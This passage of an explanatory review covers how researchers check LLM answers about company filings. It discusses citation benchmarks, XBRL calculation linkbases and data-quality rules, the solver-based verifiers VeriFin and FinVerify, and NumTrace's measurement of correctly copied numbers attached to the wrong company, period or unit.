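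The sample also seems small. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but the published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30. The researchers checked 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but did not report how often they agreed with them. They work for PwC, a consultancy. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that may do better.

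More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The results for links and relevance hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine too many sources. Longer searches may also produce more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

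Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through multi-agent systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. About 31 percent of that agent's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. An LLM judge classified the errors, and it agreed with human verdicts on 76 percent of 50 sentences.

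Two changes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points: telling the writing agent not to use uncited information, and giving it original extracts instead of another agent's notes. Keeping the exact source text beside each claim also lets fixed code check the quotation at the end.

### Citations to company reports

In finance, the model often receives the documents directly, so the remaining task is to cite the right passage. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,008 questions that compare two companies' quarterly reports. Finance experts marked the paragraphs that support each part of the answer.

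Precision is the share of the model's cited paragraphs that the experts also marked, and recall is the share of the experts' paragraphs that the model cited. If the experts marked two paragraphs and the model cited those two plus two others, precision is 50 percent and recall is 100 percent.

When GPT-4o added citations after writing its answer, its precision was 49 percent and its recall was 78 percent. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest precision of the eight models, at 54 percent. An extra cited paragraph may still be correct, since a report can state the same fact twice, but it gives the reader more to check. All eight models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

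The benchmark's LLM judge was least reliable at assessing whether the reports supported the claims. Its scores for this had a correlation of 0.63 with those of human experts, compared with 0.85 for its overall scores. Long and colleagues also examined 150 answers from GPT-4o. A quarter of the errors involved missing or unsuitable evidence, and a fifth involved extracting numbers or calculating with them, including cases where only a table header gave the unit.

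More recent models still often give a right answer with the wrong evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDFs, including financial documents. The models had to answer each question and mark the region of the page that supported the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but 59.0 when both the answer and the region had to be right. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 and 17.5 on the same two measures.

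Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 76.0 for both together, though another Gemini model had helped select the reference evidence. A model can also use the right passage but score low because it marks the coordinates on the page badly. A program can avoid this problem by asking the model for the exact words and then finding their position on the page.

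## Recomputing a figure from filed company data

A quotation can show that a figure appears in a company's report, but a program can often recompute the figure as well. Companies listed in the United States file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, in the XBRL format mentioned earlier. Each number has labels that identify what it measures, and the filing also lists which numbers add up to which totals. A program can look up the inputs, do the calculation and compare the result with the model's answer.

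### What a filed fact contains

In XBRL, each reported number is a fact. Northfield's research spending for FY2025 would look roughly like this:

| Part of the fact | Content |
|---|---|
| Company | Northfield |
| Concept | `ResearchAndDevelopmentExpense` |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 125,500,000 |
| Precision | nearest 100,000 |

The concept comes from a taxonomy, a published dictionary of accounting items. American companies use the taxonomy for US GAAP, the national accounting rules, and may add their own concepts. The value is in full dollars even if the printed report shows millions, so a program can't misread the scale.

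A program has to work out which dates a period like "FY2025" covers. Apple's fiscal year 2025, for example, ended on 27 September 2025, according to Apple's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the SEC.

XBRL International's *Positive and negative values* explains that companies report a profit and a loss under the same concept, so only the value's sign distinguishes them.

A fact can also have a dimension, which limits it to part of the company, such as one product or one class of shares. Northfield might file one revenue fact for the whole company and another for each product, all with the same concept and period. A program that searches only by concept and period would find several numbers and could pick the wrong one.

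### The calculation linkbase

A filing consists of several linked files. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FINAUDITING*, a benchmark built from such filings, describe six of them. The instance document holds the facts, and the calculation linkbase specifies how they add up. For each total, the linkbase lists the parts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each with a weight *w* of +1 or −1:

total = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

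Northfield's two expenses have a weight of +1, so operating expenses are 287.1 + 125.5 = 412.6 million dollars. For gross profit, revenue has a weight of +1 and the cost of goods sold has a weight of −1. Costs can therefore be entered as positive numbers, as the taxonomy requires, and the formula subtracts them.

The rule checker in FinVerBench often lacked a complete list of parts, which the linkbase normally supplies. But each company prepares its own linkbase and may leave out a part or give one the wrong weight.

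### The Data Quality Committee's rules

XBRL US runs a Data Quality Committee that publishes free rules for finding errors in filings. In 2024, XBRL US counted 138 rules for US GAAP, some of which test thousands of concepts. The committee also works with the SEC to build rules into the regulator's own filing checks. Three of the rules check values directly:

| Rule | Condition | Published example of a violation |
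|---|---|---|
| DQC_0015 | Certain concepts are not negative | Accrued liabilities of −400,000 |
| DQC_0117 | The values in a breakdown add up to the total | Preferred stock of 0, but two series of 5,616 and 16,000 |
| DQC_0126 | The parts in the linkbase add up to the total | Operating cash flow of 16,373,000, but parts that add up to 117,309,000 |

DQC_0015 mostly catches costs that a company prints in parentheses and then wrongly files as negative numbers. The rule's documentation, XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015), also records false alarms, which arose because the rule treated some items that are usually positive as if they could never be negative. The committee removed "other income" from the list because that item can include investment losses at insurance companies, and it removed severance costs because a company may reverse an earlier estimate.

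DQC_0117 compares a total with its breakdown by a dimension such as product or class of stock. According to XBRL US's *Financial Statement Tables Dimensional Cross Check* (2021), a common cause of failure is that a company uses one revenue concept for product A and another for product B, which leaves the breakdown of each concept incomplete.

DQC_0126 uses the calculation linkbase to check the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement. XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022) limits the check to the current period and to facts without dimensions, to avoid false alarms. A mismatch then means either the linkbase or the accounts contain an error.

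In the published example, the error is probably in the linkbase or in the sign of one fact. The 14 parts include $50,368,000 that the company paid out for new mortgage loans, and the calculation adds this amount to the cash flow. Subtracting it instead gives $16,573,000, which is $200,000 more than the reported total of $16,373,000. A program that relied on the linkbase would reject the reported total as an answer, although it was probably right.

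### A rule program in the FinReason Cup

The FinReason Cup 2026 included a contest in checking filings, which Xie, Chen and colleagues describe in *FinReason Cup*, their proposal for the event. For each case, entrants receive a filing, a concept and a period, and must give both the reported value and the value that the filing's own relationships imply. For the preferred stock above, the answers would be 0 and 21,616.

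*How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes an entry that applies the three rules in ordinary code, without machine learning. It processed the 680 test cases in 1.4 seconds and got 648 right, or 95.29 percent. It tied for 15th among 23 teams, and the two winners scored 97.79 percent.

Language models had done much worse on similar cases. The best of 13 older models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 13.86 percent. But the Cup's practice cases came from the same collection, and Beskorovainyi found that at most 200 of the 332 practice cases could be answered from the files supplied, because many of the files were cut short. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could retrieve facts and linkbases themselves. Agents using DeepSeek-V3.2 had accuracies from 15.92 to 46.77 percent, depending on the software around the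 model.

The task also suits a rule program unusually well, because the public rules produced the reference answers. Every case also contains a violation that those rules had already found. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), which uses the same three rules, points out that such a test does not measure false alarms on correct filings.

The contest's judge checked each answer's format, then its reported value, then its calculated value, and classified each wrong answer by the first check it failed. An answer with the right reported value and the wrong calculated value counted as a calculation error. Most of the winners' errors were of this kind, which suggests that their systems were bad at arithmetic.

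Beskorovainyi shows that most of the two winners' calculation errors were not mistakes in addition. In the DQC_0015 cases, the calculated value is the reported value with its sign reversed, so no addition is needed. One winner made 14 errors on these cases but only 3 format or extraction errors in the whole test, so at least 11 of its 12 calculation errors came from these cases. For the other winner, at least 12 of 13 did. These counts assume that the sign reversal holds in the test set, whose answers are unpublished, as it did in all 110 practice cases for this rule.

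Two other failures can produce this label. A system may add up parts when it should reverse a sign. It may also pick the wrong fact but reverse its sign correctly, and the judge may miss that the reported value is wrong. The official judge was a language model, and it seems to have been lenient about reported values. On one entry that was scored twice, it recorded 27 extraction errors and 427 calculation errors, while a fixed program recorded 74 and 390. The organisers, however, attribute the difference to the language model recognising equal numbers written in different ways.

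Picking the wrong fact is easy when a filing has several negative values for the same concept and period, each for a different part of the company, and the question doesn't specify which part. Beskorovainyi's program found 31 such cases among the 680 used during development, and a better calculator would not help with them.

### VeriFin, step by step

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, August 2026) uses four steps to check language models' numerical answers against facts in company filings.

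1. **Plan.** A language model reads the question and the evidence, and proposes the measure, period, unit, inputs and formula.
2. **Ground the inputs.** Fixed code looks for a filed fact that matches each input's concept, period and unit. It takes the value from that fact, even if the model read a different figure.
3. **Establish the formula.** The program looks for the formula in the question, then in the calculation linkbase, then in a registry of standard definitions, and finally in the text of the filing. It never takes the formula from the answer it is checking.
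4. **Test the answer.** A solver called Z3 determines whether the inputs, the formula and the answer can all be true together.

If the program cannot find an input or a complete formula, it abstains.

One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in FY2025. Hall and colleagues removed that total from the evidence, so the answering model had to calculate it.

| Millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2024 |
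|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 34,550 | 31,370 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 27,601 | 26,097 |
| Total operating expenses | removed | 57,467 |

The total is 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars. If *a* is the model's answer and *t* the recomputed total, the solver receives this constraint:

(*x*₁ = 34,550) and (*x*₂ = 27,601) and (*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂) and (|*t* − *a*| ≤ 0.5)

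With *a* = 62,151, all four conditions hold and VeriFin accepts the answer. If the model instead gives last year's total, 57,467, the gap is 4,684, so the last condition fails and VeriFin rejects the answer.

When the conditions conflict, Z3 reports which ones cannot all be true, and a person or a model can use this to look for the mistake. A sum like this one doesn't require the solver, since subtraction would give the same result.

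Apple reports in millions, so the 0.5 in the constraint is half a reporting unit. For a percentage with one decimal place, the tolerance is 0.05 percentage points. These tolerances allow for rounding in the answer but not in the inputs. The rule would therefore reject the correct total in XBRL International's balance sheet, described earlier, because the sum of the rounded parts differs from it by a full unit.

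### What VeriFin accepted and refused

Hall and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions, for a total of 18 settings. They built one set, XBRLFiling, from the filings of 28 American companies. The other two are selections of numerical questions from FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, which are existing question sets about financial reports. The table shows totals across the six models. The numbers of rejected wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy rates.

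| | XBRLFiling | FinanceBench | TAT-DQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per model | 600 | 67 | 403 |
| Correct answers accepted | 1,864 | 138 | 1,023 |
| Wrong answers accepted | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Correct answers rejected | 318 | 51 | 341 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 1,375 | 89 | 428 |
| Abstentions | 43 | 122 | 626 |

Two FinanceBench answers are missing from the counts because nobody could settle whether they were correct.

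VeriFin had no false accepts in any setting, so its accepted-claim precision was 100 percent each time. How much this proves depends on the number of answers it accepted. If the true precision is *p* and the answers are independent, the probability that *n* accepted answers are all correct is *p*ⁿ. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is the *p* for which this probability is 2.5 percent:

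*p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

The lower limit is 69.2 percent for 10 accepted answers and 99.3 percent for 560. The next table gives the lower limit in all 18 settings.

| Model that wrote the answers | XBRLFiling | FinanceBench | TAT-DQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.0% | 69.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.1% | 69.2% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.8% | 85.8% | 98.1% |
| Fin-o1 8B | 99.2% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
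| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% | 87.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 89.7% | 98.7% |

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, since many questions concern the same companies and the same few formulas.

Of the correct answers on which VeriFin reached a decision, it rejected 15 percent on XBRLFiling, 27 percent on FinanceBench and 25 percent on TAT-DQA. It abstained on 30 percent of the FinanceBench answers and 26 percent of the TAT-DQA answers, sometimes because it could not match a value in the evidence to the right concept.

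VeriFin's false rejections on XBRLFiling also vary more between models than a fixed check should allow. GPT-5.5 got 597 of the 600 questions right, and VeriFin rejected 37 of those answers. If the verdict depended only on the question and the number, VeriFin could reject at most 40 correct answers from any other model, counting those 37 and the three questions that GPT-5.5 got wrong. It rejected 73 correct answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The solver is deterministic, but it works from a plan written by a language model, which perhaps read some questions differently on different runs. Or the scoring may have counted some answers as correct that missed VeriFin's narrow tolerance, since Hall and colleagues mention disagreements between the two standards.

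How much VeriFin helps depends on how often the answering model is wrong. On Qwen3 30B's answers to XBRLFiling, an LLM judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong answers, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct ones and no wrong ones. On GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions, the judge accepted only one wrong answer, and two other published checkers accepted none. GPT-5.5 made so few mistakes that accepting every answer would have given a precision of 99.5 percent.

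Choosing between the judge and VeriFin was harder on TAT-DQA. The judge accepted about 370 of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 31 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers but only 282 correct ones, so someone would have to check nearly 90 more correct answers another way.

### Where the formulas came from

XBRLFiling is an easy test for this method because Hall and colleagues built its questions from calculation linkbases, the same source VeriFin uses for its formulas. VeriFin therefore nearly always finds a formula, which helps explain why it abstained on only 1.2 percent of these answers. The result shows that VeriFin can find filed inputs and combine them correctly, but it is weak evidence that VeriFin can choose the right formula when the company has not declared one.

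Many of these calculations would also be unnecessary in ordinary use. Apple's filing contains the total operating expenses, so a program could look up the total instead of calculating it. Recomputing it from the parts is still useful for finding errors in the filing.

FinanceBench has more questions about ratios and other derived measures, for which a linkbase gives no formula. VeriFin's registry supplies the definitions, but 19 of its 59 entries are specific to FinanceBench. Analysts define many ratios in more than one way. Return on assets, for instance, may use year-end assets or the average over the year. Definitions written for the benchmark make the program more likely to use the version the benchmark expects. A bank with its own definitions would have to write and test its own entries.

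The choice of questions also helped, because Hall and colleagues kept only TAT-DQA questions with a matching SEC filing and usable XBRL data. A company checking answers about private firms, press releases or older reports will have fewer filed facts to compare them with.

### How a misread period defeats a sound solver

Hall and colleagues found a correct FY2025 answer that VeriFin had rejected because it had looked up facts for FY2026. The same can happen with Northfield. Suppose a model correctly gives operating expenses of 412.6 million dollars for FY2025, but the planning step asks for FY2024 facts. The solver then receives:

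(*x*₁ = 276.0) and (*x*₂ = 122.2) and (*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂) and (|*t* − 412.6| ≤ 0.05)

The first three conditions make *t* equal to 398.2, which is 14.4 away from the answer. No values can satisfy all four conditions, so the solver correctly reports a conflict and VeriFin rejects a correct answer. The solver is sound, meaning it never reports a conflict between conditions that can all be true. But it cannot detect that the first two conditions describe the wrong year.

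Other misreadings have the same effect. In one case, VeriFin mistook the net value of property and equipment for the gross value and wrongly applied a depreciation adjustment.

A misread period can also cause a false accept. If the answering model makes the same mistake as the planner and gives 398.2, all the conditions hold and VeriFin accepts last year's figure. The tests produced no false accepts, so the planner and the answering models rarely made the same mistake. They may do so more often on vague questions, such as one about "last year", which could mislead both models in the same way.

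Showing the dates of the filed facts beside each verdict would make these errors easier to spot. A program can also compare a rejected answer with the same item in neighbouring years. If the answer exactly matches the figure for one of those years, either the answer or the plan probably has the wrong year.

### FinVerify's five groups of checks

FinVerify, published in November 2026, builds on VeriFin and adds other checks. Guan and colleagues sorted them into five groups that match the categories they had used to classify agents' errors.

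| Group | What it checks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The source was public on the date in question | A forecast made in March uses a report published in May |
| Source | The numbers appear in the evidence and agree with filed facts | A figure contradicts the company's filing |
| Comparability | Periods, units and companies match, and the answer has the requested unit | One company's 2025 figure against another's 2024 figure |
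| Accounting | The arithmetic is right and agrees with the linkbase | A total leaves out inventories |
| Financial method | The formula fits the definition of the measure | Year-end assets where the question asks for an average |

Every numerical answer must pass the source check. Fixed rules determine which other groups of checks apply. For example, the time check runs only if the question sets a cut-off date. If a question defines its own ratio, that definition overrides the registry.

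In FinVerify, only fixed checks can lead to a rejection. If a learned component such as an entailment model finds a fault, the system abstains. But a language model prepares the inputs, so FinVerify can misread a period, as VeriFin can.

The model's answer on Texas Instruments' current assets, described earlier, shows why one group of checks is not enough. It passed the checks on time, source and comparability, and its arithmetic was right, but it contained an error that only the company's linkbase exposed.

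FinVerify's solver allows a gap of 0.01 percent, which is 1.375 million dollars for this total. The same rule would allow a gap of about 6.2 million dollars for Apple's operating expenses, where VeriFin allows 0.5 million. The solver also tries the answer multiplied by 100 and the answer divided by 100, so that 3.6 percent and 0.036 can match. A separate comparability check then has to catch answers on the wrong scale.

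### Results with and without filed data

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five benchmarks. The table's figures for the share of wrong answers accepted exclude answers without a usable number.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions | Precision | LLM judge's precision | Precision if all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | 1 of 96 (1%) | 17 | 4 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 83.9% |
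| Agent answers (357) | 21 of 190 (11%) | 65 | 67 | 76.7% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| FinanceBench (67) | 4 of 22 (18%) | 6 | 17 | 87.9% | 69.7% | 67.2% |
| FinQA (600) | 49 of 93 (53%) | 46 | 83 | 89.0% | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| TAT-QA (600) | 43 of 54 (80%) | 13 | 39 | 92.1% | 93.1% | 90.9% |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify reached a decision on 596 of the 600 answers and accepted one of the 96 wrong ones. That rate is more informative than one error in 596, because most of the answers were correct. As with VeriFin, the questions came from the linkbases that the program consulted. For 591 answers, it had a filed relationship to check against and recomputed the total without using the solver.

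FinQA and TAT-QA supply only a passage and a table, with no filed facts. On both datasets, FinVerify accepted most of the wrong answers. Its precision still looks high because the model that wrote the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5, was usually right. On TAT-QA, FinVerify rejected only four wrong answers, and its precision was 1.2 percentage points higher than if it had accepted every answer.

The LLM judge is a weak baseline in these tests because it was given less of the companies' filings than FinVerify was, on XBRLFiling and FinanceBench as well as on the agent answers. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with the same evidence would make a fairer comparison.

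Missing evidence does not explain all of the judge's mistakes. On FinQA and TAT-QA, both methods had the same passage and table, yet the judge rejected 333 and 338 correct answers, respectively, while FinVerify rejected 46 and 13. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with a fixed prompt and no worked examples, so a stronger model or a better prompt might reject far fewer correct answers.

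Guan and colleagues used answers and correctness labels that Hall and colleagues had released, so readers can compare the published counts for FinVerify and VeriFin on the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote. Guan and colleagues did not compare the two themselves.

| | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Wrong rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling, VeriFin | 455 | 0 | 46 | 92 | 7 |
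| XBRLFiling, FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 17 | 94 | 4 |
| FinanceBench, VeriFin | 28 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| FinanceBench, FinVerify | 29 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify accepted 29 more correct answers and one more wrong one, a difference in wrong answers that could easily be chance. On FinanceBench, VeriFin had the advantage of definitions written for that benchmark. Some of FinVerify's four false accepts there may be correct answers that were mislabeled. In one, the model answered 20.0 and the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion".

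FinVerify's precision was lowest on the agent answers, which are the closest to real financial analysis. These answers often contain several connected claims, so FinVerify calls a language model several times before running any fixed check, to work out which facts the question requires and match the agent's claims to tables in the filings. Each call can introduce an error. FinVerify also rejects an answer that leaves out a required claim, so a correct answer can fail if the list of required claims is wrong.

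Precision may be even lower on new questions, because the groups of checks come from the wrong answers in this same set. Guan and colleagues also did not measure what each group contributes, so the results don't show whether the checks on time, comparability and financial method add much to the recomputation that VeriFin already performed.

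## Right numbers with the wrong company, period or unit

Models commonly copy a number correctly from a real filing but attach it to the wrong company, item, period, unit or part of the business. The misread year that can defeat a solver is one example. Many checks miss this error because the number appears in the source and often adds up with the numbers around it. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call it "right number, wrong account" in *NumTrace* and measure how often it happens.

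### One firm's 256 shares

One of their questions was how many shares in Take-Two Interactive, a video-game publisher, the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, but the correct figure was 2,854,645.

The 256 came from a Form 13F, a quarterly list of holdings that the SEC requires from managers who control at least 100 million dollars of certain securities, mainly listed shares. The number was right for one firm, but three firms reported parts of the group's holding. The question explicitly asked for Point72's own reports and those of any affiliated managers that file part of its holdings.

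Nothing beside the 256 shows that it is only part of a total. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), a manager may list some holdings in its own filing while another manager's filing lists the rest. When a filing covers several managers, its summary page assigns a number to each of the other managers, and column 7 of the table repeats that number beside the relevant shares. To get a group total, a program has to collect the filings, match the numbers to names and add up the right rows.

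The unit is just as easy to miss. Filings made before 3 January 2023 give values in thousands of dollars, and later ones give them in dollars. An entry of 150,000 therefore means 150 million dollars in an earlier filing and 150,000 dollars in a later one. Because the unit depends on the filing date, an original filing and its amendment can use different units for the same quarter. An amendment can either replace the earlier filing or add holdings to it, and a program that confuses the two will count some shares twice or leave some out.

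### Separate verdicts for value and binding

NumTrace, published in October 2026, has 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all of them SEC filings. Of these questions, 220 concern holdings on Form 13F, 200 concern deferred compensation (pay that a company owes its executives but will hand over later), and 120 concern ordinary financial statements. A program extracts each number from an agent's report and gives it three verdicts:

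- **Value:** the digits match the cited source. For a calculated number, the inputs match their sources and the arithmetic is right.
- **Binding:** the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the report gives it. Scope means how much the number covers, such as one manager or a whole group.
- **Support:** the cited document is authoritative and backs both the number and its binding.

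The 256 shares pass on value and fail on binding and support. Zhu and colleagues give a real failure for each part of the binding, with one example covering both entity and scope:

| Wrong part | What the agent reported | What the filings show |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | 256 shares as the Point72 group's holding | 256 is one firm's holding |
| Concept | $4,892 million as ExxonMobil's debt due within one year | That is only the long-term debt falling due; bank loans bring the total to $4,955 million |
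| Period | $7,832 million as the part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, at the end of fiscal 2026 | That figure comes from a first-quarter report; the year-end figure is $9,227 million |
| Unit | $0.54 million of deferred pay at JPMorgan | The table gives $542, in dollars |

The value and binding verdicts have to stay together for each claim. Let *V*ᵢ be 1 if claim *i* passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let *B*ᵢ do the same for binding. Among *N* claims, the share with the right number and the wrong account is

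(1/*N*) × [*V*₁(1 − *B*₁) + *V*₂(1 − *B*₂) + … + *V*ₙ(1 − *B*ₙ)].

The two separate pass rates do not determine this share, as a made-up example from the paper shows:

| | Passes both | Value only | Binding only | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 claims | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second 100 claims | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both sets have a 90 percent pass rate on both value and binding, but the first contains ten correctly copied numbers with the wrong meaning, while the second contains none.

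### What three agents got wrong

Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the same surrounding software. Each model wrote up to six searches, quoted the lines it needed, chose formulas and wrote a short report with citations.

| | Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Claims that failed any check | 110 | 92 | 345 |
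| Right number, wrong account | 90 | 71 | 233 |
| Share of failing claims | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

The models rarely miscopied a number. On every type of filing, at least 91.6 percent of each agent's claims passed on value. The percentage that passed on binding varied much more, as the next table shows.

| Subject of the question | Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.2 | 99.3 | 92.5 |
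| Deferred compensation | 99.0 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| Form 13F, all questions | 81.8 | 82.7 | 65.4 |
| Form 13F, one manager's position | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Form 13F, a manager's three largest positions | 89.7 | 91.7 | 64.2 |
| Form 13F, a group's total | 48.5 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

On group totals, about 91 percent of claims passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check and a little over a third passed both. Half of the wrong-account errors on these totals gave a single manager's position as the total. For example, Claude gave the Prudential group's holding of Broadcom as 23,240,649 shares, which was the position of one member, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203.

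Even these scores may overstate the agents' skill. In 24 of the 60 questions, no other manager's shares counted that quarter, so the correct total was just the sum of the filer's own rows. An agent that always ignored the rest of the group would get 40 percent of the questions right, which is close to what the three agents achieved. All these rates are uncertain because there were only nine usable groups.

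### How reliable the counts are

A financial analyst checked 360 of the claims against the filings. When the sample is weighted to represent all the scored claims, the analyst judged the binding correct in 88.0 percent of them and the program in 90.6 percent. About 5 percent of the claims the program passed on binding were wrong, and about 20 percent of those it failed were right. The program was too lenient on group totals, where the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled claims the program had passed and accepted only 1 of the 59 it had failed. The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the judgments.

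The program needed a lot of repair before it reached this accuracy. In an early version, Claude's pass rate on binding was 70.8 percent. After Zhu and colleagues fixed the faults they found, the pass rate for the same answers was 93.8 percent. Anyone who builds a similar check should look at a sample of its rejections before attributing them to model errors.

Weak retrieval explains some of the agents' errors. In a separate test with standard searches, the search tool found all the necessary text for 57 percent of the questions, but for only 10 percent of questions about a manager's three largest positions. An agent that can open and read whole filings might do better.

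The reference answers also depend on 216 rules. Official instructions or regulations fix 22 of them, and Zhu and colleagues chose the other 194. For example, in 9 of the 12 questions about long-term debt, the reference answer includes the part due within a year, which the XBRL definition does not specify. A programmer who worked only from the written rules got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled values. That shows the code follows the rules, but other reasonable rules would change some answers.

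Despite its name, the class of wrong-account errors includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, such as a change in value calculated for the wrong security, and every error of scale, because the value check ignores factors of a thousand. Excluding claims whose only fault was a calculated result that missed the reference value, the class makes up 72 percent of the failing claims for Claude, 62 percent for GPT and 54 percent for DeepSeek. In 37 of the 394 errors, the figure was correct but came from the wrong place. For example, one agent took a 50 percent limit on deferred pay from Apple's fiscal 2024 document instead of the fiscal 2022 one, and the limit was the same in both.

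The scores do not rank the agents well. Claude and GPT declined to answer more than 17 percent of the requested items, while DeepSeek declined 3.3 percent. The program could not score 36.8 percent of Claude's claims, compared with 4.3 percent of GPT's.

### The causes of 190 wrong answers

For FinVerify, Guan and colleagues classified 190 wrong answers by financial agents, using complete answers instead of single numbers. The table below adds a last column showing whether a program could find such errors if someone had written down the intended binding.

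| Category | What it covers | Answers | Share | Checkable with a written binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% | Wrong figures, yes; missing evidence leads to abstention |
| Financial method | Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% | Only if the formula is written down too; interpretation mostly not |
| Comparability | Entities, units or measures that don't match | 8 | 4.2% | Yes |
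| Time | Wrong, outdated or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Accounting integrity | Arithmetic, sign or accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% | Mostly checkable without one |

These labels came from single model calls that nobody checked, and each answer got only one label. A figure from the wrong year could be labeled as wrong evidence or as a wrong period, so the 1.6 percent for time does not show that wrong years are rare. In NumTrace, periods accounted for 13 percent of the wrong-account errors. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark built on company filings, avoids some of this overlap by listing the wrong period, unit, entity and metric as separate error types.

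In one answer from the set, an agent describing the performance of Walmart's domestic and foreign operations reported that foreign income had fallen 8.9 percent, when it had risen 65.6 percent. The agent had used the table for total income before tax instead of the one for continuing operations. Re-running its calculation would have given the same wrong figure, but checking which measure of income it had used would have exposed the mistake.

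### Writing down the intended binding

Northfield's wrong year shows how a written binding turns an error of meaning into a simple comparison. Suppose a user asks for operating expenses in FY2025 and a model returns last year's figure, 398.2 million dollars. It passes the schema and sum checks, as before, but a program that has the intended binding can compare it with the labels on the filed fact:

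| Field | Intended | Filed fact for 398.2 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Northfield | Northfield | yes |
| Concept | Operating expenses | Operating expenses | yes |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | 1 January to 31 December 2024 | **no** |
| Unit | US dollars | US dollars | yes |
| Scope | Whole company | Whole company | yes |

The program can reject the answer without knowing the correct figure. The same comparison catches research spending reported as total expenses, or one division's costs reported as the company's. This check resembles the earlier one on numeric identifiers in SQL filters.

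Dates identify a figure's period better than a label such as "FY2025". Guan and colleagues describe an agent that compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024, and they treat this as a period error. But Walmart's fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025, one month after Tesla's fiscal 2024, so the two periods almost coincide. Whether the comparison is wrong depends on whether the user wanted matching labels or matching months.

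The source needs clear labels as well. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked models about Indian investment funds and gave them data with vague field names. One record contained only the category "Equity" and a field called `growth` with the value 84,955. When asked for the net inflow, GPT-4.1 reported 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). The field held the monthly change in assets, which includes market gains, and the net inflow was 29,329 crore.

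Three older models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases when they received a single, vaguely labelled figure that did not measure the requested quantity. They gave 7 wrong answers when they received all the candidate figures with clear labels. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, was wrong in 38 of 126 cases with the vague data and mostly pointed out the gap or asked a question instead.

Field descriptions also helped a model that judged the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol identified 23 of 44 mislabelled figures when given the question, the answer and the data, and 40 when also given a description of each field. But it still accepted 42 of 52 answers that relied on one unstated reading of a vague question, because those answers fit the question as asked.

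### Questions with several correct answers

A written binding doesn't help when nobody knows what the user meant. "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least five correct answers, which Yadav and colleagues calculated from public price records up to September 2026:

| How the investor bought the fund | Period | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Through a distributor | 3 years | 13.97% |
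| Directly | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Through a distributor, with regular payouts | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Directly, 5,000 rupees a month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Directly, in a single payment | 5 years | 15.67% |

A program can detect that the request doesn't specify the period or the type of purchase, calculate the return for each interpretation, and ignore the ambiguity if the results agree within rounding. If they differ, as they do here, it can require the answer to include the interpretation used. It can't determine which interpretation the user wanted.

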